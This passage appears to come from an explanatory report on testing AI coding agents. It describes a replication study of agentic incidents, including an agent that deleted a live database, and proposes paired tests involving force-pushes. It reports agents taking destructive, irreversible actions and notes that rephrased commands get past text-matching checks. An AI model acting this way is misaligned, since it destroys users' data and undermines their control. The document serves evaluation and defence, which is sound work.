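For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests, each with a control that lacks only the alleged cause. One is based on a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. In the rebuilt version, the project's test suite uses the live database, so running it wipes the data. In the control, the suite uses a temporary database. Across all incidents, agents built on five recent models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared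 with at most 1 percent in the controls.

The same method would work for Alice, using two repositories that differ only in whether Ben has pushed a commit she lacks. A system that forces every push does harm only in the repository with Ben's commit, while one that refuses every push fails in both. Some pairs should include a hazard that the action model represents, and others a hazard that it omits. In a third kind, Ben could push while the plan is running, to test whether the assistant notices that its information is out of date.

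Defences could be tested on the same pairs. In the rebuilt incidents, all five models caused less harm when each tool output was followed by a warning naming the hazard and its consequence. Asking the user to confirm prevented all harm, though real users may approve without reading. Checks for particular text in a command were weaker because a rephrased command could get past them.

Serious harm should be much rarer than errors, so measuring it takes more runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that if an agent does no harm in 15 runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20 percent. After 30 harmless runs, it could be as high as 11 percent. By the same formula, the rate could still be nearly 4 percent after 100 harmless runs. At that rate, a programmer who made ten requests a day would lose something about every three days.
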